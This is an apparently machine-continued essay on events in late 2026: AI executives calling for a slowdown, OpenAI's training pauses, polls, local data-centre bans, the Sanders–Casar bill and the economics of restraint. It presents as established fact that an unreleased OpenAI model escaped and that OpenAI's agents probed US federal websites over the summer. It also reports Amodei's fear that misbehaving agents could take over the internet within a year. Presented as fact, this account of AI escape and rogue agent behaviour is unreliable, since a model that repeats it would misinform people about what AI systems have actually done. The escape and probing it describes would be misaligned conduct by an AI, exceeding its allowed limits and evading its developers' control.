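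Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the summer's worst incidents, but were more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

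His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

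### A cascade, or four responses to the same events?

Granovetter's model fits the order of endorsements in the table, but it would fit any other order of the four names just as well. The model would produce this order if Amodei would speak whatever the others did, Musk once one other leader had spoken, Altman once two had and Hassabis once three had. But Altman may have been willing to go first and taken two and a half hours to post. The order shows only that Hassabis needed no more than three others to speak before him, and he may have needed none.

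Three of the four had also moved toward this position earlier. Amodei had signed the July statement, OpenAI had endorsed it, and a Google researcher who signed it named Hassabis among the leaders who already supported being able to slow down. Musk was the surprise, because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls, although he had signed the 2023 letter. So on 12 September, most of the leaders went from wanting the option to slow down to wanting to use it.

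| Explanation | What fits it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours | Messages showing that a company changed its position that day |
| Common response to the incidents | OpenAI had slowed its training by 18 August | Drafts of similar announcements from before 12 September |
| Fear of regulation | Members of Congress were demanding action before the November midterms | Interest in slowing that rises and falls with the threat of a law |
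| Commercial motive | Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares | Proposals that cost rivals more than the company making them |

OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for a common response, because the company was clearly moving towards slowing down before Amodei wrote about it publicly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped. Altman's reply to Amodei, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), describes pacing as a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". The day before the essay appeared, Altman had also told an interviewer that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

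Three rivals spoke up on the same Saturday, which the incidents cannot explain. All three were responding to the essay, and each named its author. The essay probably gave them an obvious moment to switch together, as the poll did in the blue and green experiment.

The companies were certainly thinking about regulation. With the midterms about seven weeks away, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture (rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain) or an "election-season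 psyop".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical because of Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic was ahead, had two profitable quarters behind it and was preparing to offer shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. A leading company benefits from rules that preserve the current ranking. But companies that are behind also gain if the leader slows down, so self-interest could explain Altman's and Musk's support as easily as Amodei's proposal. Because self-interest could explain any position, the claim needs more specific evidence, such as a proposed limit set just above what its sponsor plans to do.

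Sacks's dare is a fair test, and later events partly answer it. On 30 November, almost four weeks after the election, Anthropic announced a delay to its own next model, which counts against the theory that the September statements were campaign theatre. The delay is weaker evidence against the idea that companies feared regulation. Democrats had just won control of the Senate, according to the results carried by ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), and that may have made new rules more likely.

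The leaders' private messages would settle more about why they endorsed a slowdown than any public event could, and a lawsuit might bring those messages out. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. If the case reaches the stage where the companies must hand over documents, the plaintiffs will look for evidence that the leaders planned the endorsements together. Joint planning would be neither a cascade nor a common response. The same documents would also show whether anyone changed course that Saturday.

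The evidence so far suggests that the incidents made the leaders willing to speak and that the essay prompted them to do so at once. Politics and money probably made speaking easier for all of them.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI had postponed its share offering until at least 2027. The delay was expensive for its investors, and a private company may find it easier to delay a product. But waiting to sell shares does not slow research. Anthropic kept preparing its own offering. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf remarks that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay it.

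On 25 September, OpenAI took a more direct step and stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that a few hours earlier the company had disclosed that its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI had already halted development in July. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

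On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted four weeks at most. It was also narrow, because OpenAI could still release models it had already trained. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, reports that OpenAI released a new model four days after the pause began and rated its cybersecurity risk as "critical".

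Still, OpenAI, a leading developer, twice stopped its most important work voluntarily, which is more than the 2023 letter achieved. But both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, which gave its rivals little reason to stop, and none appears to have joined either pause.

Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

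AI development continued. On 5 November, ABC News reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as in the previous year. On 18 November, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, which the testing company Artificial Analysis described as a continued acceleration.

Neither fact proves that the September promises were empty. A model that goes on sale in November results from decisions made months earlier, and a comparison with the previous year mostly measures what happened before the essay. Amodei himself had given the acceleration as a reason to slow down. But these figures do rule out a slowdown large enough to see from outside. Only people with access to each company's research could detect a smaller one, by comparing the pace of that research before and after September.

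### How much time does six weeks buy?

The clearest change in conduct came at the end of November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

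Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect of this delay and of two possible waiting periods. Amodei wants the law to require the longer waiting period.

| Measure | Median delay in the model |
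|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days instead | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

By this estimate, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about two to three days. The main reason is that engineers kept improving their methods in smaller experiments during the delay, so a run that starts in January can begin with better methods than one that started in November.

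A waiting period for every new model does more for restraint than one long delay, because each wait slightly weakens the loop in which models help to build their successors. That loop is currently the strongest reinforcing feedback in the industry.

These are uncertain forecasts from a model, and the waiting-period figures assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. The figure also measures only delay. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its models much harder to steal, the world is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, writes that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to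 safety.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A company that holds back for six weeks may lose a good deal of its position while barely postponing the danger, which makes a developer reluctant to hold back alone. Anthropic had made the same argument before September. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays the company's remark that one company's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

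The two companies also held back training at different times. OpenAI had resumed training by 23 October, and Anthropic's delay ran from November. As far as their announcements show, no two of the four held back a major training run at the same time, so neither company's restraint could make the other's easier.

### Speech moved further than conduct

The leaders of four American companies came close to a tipping point in what they said. A position that most of them had approached only cautiously became their shared view within a day, and it lasted. Amodei repeated it in November, and in December *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still discussed OpenAI's wish to pace. But the view did not spread to the White House, and Berkowitz found nobody in China who had changed their mind in a similar way. A group of four is too small to show where the threshold was.

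It helped that the leaders had agreed to so little. Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, and said it did not mean halting training. In the second essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Berkowitz noted that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. A chief executive could support pacing and release a new model in the same month, just as some members of Congress voted for the freeze and then for the MX missile.

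The practice of letting in outside evaluators did begin to spread. Anthropic promised to do it, OpenAI promised the same within hours, and Amodei says the White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry 17 days later. He calls his theory of how this works a "race to the top." He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practices they named.

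This is one of the few reinforcing loops that favour caution. Amodei admits its main drawback, which is that it works best for the company in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. It also seems likely to work best for practices that demand little of a company. A company competing for researchers may well copy a rival's use of evaluators, but it is less likely to copy a long halt in training, which would give those researchers less to do.

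Evaluators could let companies check one another's promises, and Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that a bank supervisor can back every request with government penalties. An evaluator without that power can report that a company has broken its promise. That report might be enough to make the other companies abandon their restraint, but it would not make the first company resume its own.

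Amodei's other two conditions were harder to meet. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because slowing any further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In September he hoped that slowing down would buy "even an extra year or two" for alignment research, but in November he put the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his own figures, American companies could give up their entire lead and still gain less than two years, and probably less than one.

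Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, a conclusion Amodei avoids. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. It wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take and how China would respond to an American pause, and no government has yet tried a pause. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but their agreement does not limit AI training.

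The American companies did so little to slow down because they were more worried about one another than about losing their lead over China. Even if every day of Anthropic's delay had counted in full, it would have used up less than a quarter of a six-month lead, so the companies had room for a longer slowdown than any of them tried.

Competition law makes that worry harder to resolve. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and the subscribers filed their lawsuit six days later. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to the Associated Press, Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

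He was right about evaluators, waiting periods and delays, all of which a company can adopt by itself. But a company that offers to slow down if its competitors do is proposing an agreement to hold back products, which competition law exists to prevent. Chief executives who are each waiting for the others to slow down need that kind of agreement. The government could make it legal, with conditions to stop the companies from using it to raise prices or shut out rivals, but the administration that would have to do so had just asked them to press ahead.

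## Public opposition to AI: polls, data-centre bans and bills

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower AI development, and the White House refused. Voters could make refusing politically riskier. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but most thought so before September, and that month's warnings seem to have changed few minds. Opponents of AI have had more success in towns and counties, where they have won hundreds of bans and pauses on new data centres.

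### Opinion before and after September

The most useful polls repeat the same question over time. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The last row below comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published after the companies' warnings.

| Published | More harm than good | More good than harm |
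|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| 30 March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| 30 September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

Pessimism rose by 11 points in the year before the warnings and then levelled off. However, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% of 1,277 adults in the monthly Reuters/Ipsos poll said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was 3 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

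In that poll, 69% of people had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development, so inattention doesn't explain the small change. Perhaps most of the people such warnings could alarm were already worried.

Polls about the pace of AI are harder to compare because the wording differs. In a January Fox News survey, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and a second YouGov poll found 65% three weeks later. The lower figure may not mean that opinion changed. The answers in the first YouGov poll add up to 100% and those in the second to only 88%, presumably because more people could say they weren't sure. Among people who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74% said AI was advancing too quickly.

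*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in a poll of 2,140 adults by the survey centre AP-NORC on 24–28 September. None of these figures suggests a jump that month. The rise looks gradual, and most of the increase that pollsters measured came before the warnings.

### How much would people give up?

More people want to slow AI than to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

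A ban on superintelligence is more popular than a halt to AI development, perhaps because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and banning it would take nothing away from people who use AI today. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

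The nuclear freeze lost much of its support when pollsters asked about a freeze that favoured the Soviet Union. Reuters/Ipsos asked a roughly similar question about AI, and 73% said developing it safely and responsibly was more important for the United States than keeping a lead over other countries, while 23% said the opposite. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. Support for caution therefore seems less conditional than support for the freeze was, though neither question asked people to imagine that China had already pulled ahead.

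The pollsters also did not ask respondents whether they would change their vote, pay higher prices or join a march, so the results show how widespread the worry is but very little about how much people would do about it. Worried voters have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

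### How data-centre bans spread

Companies train and run AI on computers housed in data centres. These buildings need planning permission, so a town council with no other power over OpenAI can still refuse it permission to build one.

Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counted over 300 local bans and moratoria (temporary pauses) between 2023 and the end of June 2026. The great majority dated from 2026, and most were in the Midwest and South. By early August most states had at least one, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. In one week of September, eight more places approved a moratorium and Woodford County passed Kentucky's first permanent ban (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*). Scripps News published a later count on 7 October in *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

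The reported count grew by almost 200 in 14 weeks, or about 14 a week. These totals come from different trackers, though, and some of the growth may come from looser definitions of a ban. Another outlet was still using "300-plus" in mid-October.

Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centres by 4 November, and the side favouring tighter controls won 46 of them, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Three days after the midterm elections, the mayor of Boise, Idaho, proposed a moratorium on very large data centres, and the council approved it the following week.

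Boise had no applications for such a building. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before anyone had proposed a specific project. We would expect this if places were copying one another, and they have a plausible reason to. If a developer will build in one of ten similar counties, each has a 10% chance of getting the data centre. If five of them ban it, each of the others has a 20% chance, and if nine do, the last county is certain to get it. Each ban therefore gives the remaining counties a stronger reason to pass their own, much as each new member of the Montreal Protocol made it costlier to stay out.

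There is balancing feedback too. A developer with few sites left can offer the remaining counties more tax revenue or cheaper power, and some will accept.

Nobody seems to have shown that one locality's ban caused another's. Towns that watch the same news and face the same electricity prices may act at the same time without influencing each other. Inaction by state governments is another shared cause. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) attributes at least 26 local resolutions, moratoria and bans, passed or proposed since June, to slow state regulation, and Boise's mayor also cited the lack of a statewide moratorium. A better test would be whether places next to a new ban pass their own sooner than similar places farther away.

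States have been slower to follow one another. New York launched the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, but Aton found that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to copy it.

### Are people objecting to AI or to the building?

The investor Mark Cuban thinks data centres "have become a proxy for the hate towards AI" and the wealth it concentrates, and that the fight has nothing to do with the data centres themselves. Wilkins (2026), who reports the remark in *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared*, doubts that people care so little about power bills, water and pollution.

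The official reasons are local. Memphis listed electricity demand, water, backup generators, noise, vibration, traffic and air quality. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. However, official documents are weak evidence about motives. A council can regulate noise but not superintelligence, so residents who fear AI itself would have to object on local grounds such as noise.

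If the real objections to data centres are power supply, water use and noise, developers can address them by paying for their own power supply, using less water and building sound barriers. Opposition will then fade and AI will develop as fast as before. Chang notes that many communities paused projects partly to negotiate benefits, which suggests that some of them would accept a data centre in return for enough benefits.

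Many of the pauses are also short. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day one 7–5. Marshalltown, Iowa, chose four months. But Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously in November to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

### Do the bans slow AI?

Local moratoria have so far barely delayed data-centre construction in the US. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked their effects project by project, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Developers were planning about 21 gigawatts of data centres in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027.

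Most of the moratoria did not stop the data centres they targeted, because they did not cover the site, began after the permit was granted or would end before the developer needed approval. They therefore did not even move construction elsewhere. The estimate leaves out a pause by Texas's environmental regulator, which could matter more because Texas is one of the biggest data-centre markets.

Bans could have more effect on projects that developers have not yet planned. But a company short of computing power may well keep training its most capable model and limit what ordinary customers can use instead. The chips could also go to another country. Data-centre bans are therefore a poor substitute for a limit on training, even if they spread quickly.

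### Petitions, protests and bills

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

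Such a broad list of signatories makes the cause harder to dismiss as partisan. But signing takes little effort, and far fewer people have been willing to march. PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew about 60 people, far short of 3.5% of the UK population.

Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on 3 September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later, so his resignation did not prompt the proposal. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced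 AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These endorsements are better evidence than the July statement that private opposition is becoming public, because the bill would stop much of their employers' work.

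Laws that ask less of the companies have done better.

| Measure | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar duties | Law |
| Proposed ten-year federal block on state AI regulation (2025) | Would have stopped states from regulating AI | Senate removed it by 99–1 |
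| New York's data-centre moratorium (2026) | Pauses new hyperscale data centres | Launched by the governor |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | Not passed |

Legislators have been willing to demand information from AI companies and to protect the states' right to regulate them, but none of the measures that succeeded limits how capable a model can be. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Democrats' victory in the Senate helps only a little, because Trump could veto the bill and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

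### Do people know how many others agree?

Even a large majority may do nothing if its members think they are few. The best evidence comes from climate change. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that 43% of others in their country would do the same. The average guess was too low in every country.

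A gap like that could hold back people who would act if enough others did. Someone who would contribute if at least 60% of others were willing stays out while believing the figure is 43%. Campaigners could change this person's decision by showing that 69% are willing, without having to change what the person wants.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change their behaviour. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott studied 500 young married men in Riyadh. The vast majority privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told half of them the true figure. A few months later, about 6% of these men's wives had interviewed for a job outside the home, compared with about 1% of the other men's wives.

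No one appears to have measured the same gap for AI, or tested whether closing it makes people act. The gap may be smaller for AI because the news has covered Americans' dislike of AI so heavily, but it could still exist within a party. For example, Republicans who hear Trump reject a slowdown may not realise that 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

Politicians may misjudge public opinion more than voters do. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were. If members of Congress similarly underestimate support for AI safety rules, correcting them could matter more than correcting the public, because they have votes to cast, just as the men in Riyadh had a decision to make at home. Most voters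 who learn that others share their fear of AI have no comparable decision to make.

### Party, money and habit

The share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

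YouGov's May polls found gaps of 9 and 5 points between the parties on the pace of AI, whereas the AP-NORC poll in September found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too fast". Some of that difference may come from the pollsters' methods, but if the gap did widen, a tipping point is less likely. In the experiment with Trump and Biden labels, a change that spread easily under neutral labels stopped spreading once people associated it with a party. Sanders is an effective advocate on the left, but Republicans may be less willing to support restraint on AI if they associate it with him.

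*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Because both parties support human control, a proposal for it may spread further than a proposal to ban a technology.

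The industry has also put money into politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Such spending probably matters more in Congress, where a few well-placed members can stall a bill, than in a county referendum on a data centre.

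Worry alone evidently doesn't stop people from using AI. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%. YouGov found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly.

There are some signs that people are using AI less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July, while the share who never used it rose from 16% to 21%. Daily use fell in every age group, so the summer holidays are unlikely to be the whole explanation. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% of people in Britain deliberately limit their use, largely because of privacy and security.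 People who limit their use to protect their own data would not necessarily support a limit on training.

Making warnings about AI more frightening may not help. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could act effectively. Otherwise, people were more likely to respond defensively, for instance by denying the danger. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Few of them can do anything about a training run, but they can vote against a data centre, which may be one reason why opposition to AI has gone furthest over data centres.

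## Whether the chance for restraint closes as dependence on AI grows

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. If their reliance grows faster than their worry, restraint that is possible today could become impossible in a few years. This possibility is the main argument for acting quickly. The evidence for it is mixed, because the economic dependence researchers can measure is smaller than headlines suggest, and the more alarming kinds of dependence are mostly predictions.

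### A critical share that rises

In the simple model of racing developers, a developer gains more from restraint than from racing once the share of developers practising restraint exceeds c/b, where c is the gain from racing and b is the gain from restraint when everyone practises it. If b is 100, raising c from 30 to 70 raises the critical share from 30% to 70%, and if c exceeds 100, no share is large enough.

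Suppose c starts at 30 and grows by 20% a year, because businesses, governments and users will pay more for each improvement. A coalition of 40% of developers would have only about 19 months in which it could tip the rest. A coalition of 70% would have a little over four and a half years. After about six and a half years, restraint wouldn't last even if every developer had adopted it.

These dates depend heavily on the assumption that b stays the same. More capable AI is probably more dangerous, so the gain from stopping together should grow too.

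| Years from now | Gain from racing (c) | Critical share if b stays at 100 | Critical share if b grows by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 43 | 43% | 36% |
| 4 | 62 | 62% | 42% |
| 6 | 90 | 90% | 51% |
| 7 | 107 | None | 55% |

If b grew by more than 20% a year, the critical share would fall. Recent history gives this some support, since restraint has not so far become rarer as dependence has grown. No leading company stopped training after the open letter of 2023, when far fewer businesses relied on AI, but OpenAI stopped twice in 2026.

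The model also assumes that c grows regardless of what developers do. If c grows because each new model can do more than the last, restraint would slow that growth, which would help the restraint last. But if businesses keep finding new uses for existing models, c will keep rising during a halt, and a halt that began at c = 30 could still collapse once c passed 100.

A frightening accident could lower c, because customers might leave, insurers might refuse cover and governments might threaten penalties. It could also raise b, because developers would see more value in stopping together. If c fell from 70 to 40 and b rose from 100 to 160, the critical share would drop from 70% to 25%. Restraint could continue after the fright faded, because if every developer had joined by the time c and b returned to 70 and 100, each would get 100 by staying and 70 by leaving. OpenAI's pause in September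 2026 followed a scare of this kind, but no rival appears to have joined it.

### Using AI and building the next model

Much of what people call dependence on AI would make it hard to switch AI off, which is more than most advocates of restraint want. A hospital that relies on today's AI loses nothing immediately when a developer stops training the next model. Dependence obstructs a halt in development less directly, because customers move to whichever company has the better model and investors have paid for growth that existing models may not deliver.

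The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that American spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is already a larger share than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. The biggest cloud companies expect to spend more, about $1 trillion in 2027, according to a forecast in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

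Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. The building work has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6%. If the building stopped and the share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point the year after, which Furman describes as "nothing resembling a recession".

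Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, thinks the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". The two views differ partly because they compare different things. Comparing AI investment with total growth gives a large figure, but it leaves out imports and the other projects that companies would have built at lower interest rates. Private investment outside AI has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1% since 2023–24. Estimates also vary by definition. The research group Epoch AI uses a narrower one and put data-centre investment at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026.

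Furman's estimate seems the better guide to what a halt would cost, although he presents it as the output of one model. In the Fed's model, a crash is a boom in reverse, but real investors may panic. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so the losses would be concentrated in a few very visible shares that many people hold in their pensions. A government could therefore be afraid to order a halt even if it could afford one.

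Money already spent also makes racing more attractive. Suppose a training run would be worth $10 billion to a company and needs $8 billion of chips and $1 billion of electricity. Before buying the chips, the company would gain $1 billion by going ahead. Once it owns them, it would gain $9 billion. But the same chips can run existing models for paying customers. If that would earn $6 billion after electricity costs, training is worth only $3 billion more. Owning a data centre therefore gives a company a much stronger incentive to stay in AI than to build the next model.

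Debt makes it harder for AI companies to slow down, because a company that borrows has to keep paying its lenders, while one that builds from its profits can slow down when it likes. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a shift from profits to borrowing. If the shift continues, a pause of the same length will threaten more companies each year.

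### Skills, institutions and political money

A more radical version of the argument is that people could lose the ability to govern at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI, without any hostile machine, could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need their taxes, their labour and their willingness to serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, people lose bargaining power that they used to have without organising. A group that has become richer through AI can also use its wealth to shape laws and opinion in favour of more AI.

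If they are right, the hysteresis could be severe, because restoring people's influence would mean retraining a workforce and rebuilding institutions against the wishes of whoever had gained from the change. But this is an argument about where present incentives lead, and nobody has measured the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people slowly lose power. A turn to restraint would interrupt that progress, so the scenario alone cannot show that such a turn is impossible.

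Researchers have measured loss of skill only in narrow settings. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28% of colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22% of those they later did without it. The two groups of patients were different, so AI may not explain the whole drop. The comparison also doesn't show how quickly the doctors could have recovered the skill, and such a loss would be hard to reverse if recovery were slow. For restraint, the more relevant skill is a regulator's ability to check an AI company's claims without relying on that company's models.

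Political spending by AI companies and investors is easier to count, but nobody knows how many votes it has changed. The industry has not yet won the results one would expect if it had captured the political system, as the Senate vote on state regulation and the local ballots on data centres showed.

Share ownership might matter more in the long run. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, including pension funds and small investors, so more voters will lose money if development slows. But people who own a little of an AI company through a pension may still care more about their jobs or their safety.

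### When AI takes part in the argument

AI could also change what people think about restraint. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that talking with a model could shift people's political views. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is direct evidence about human opinion, but a change in one person's answers after a conversation is much smaller than a change in a social norm.

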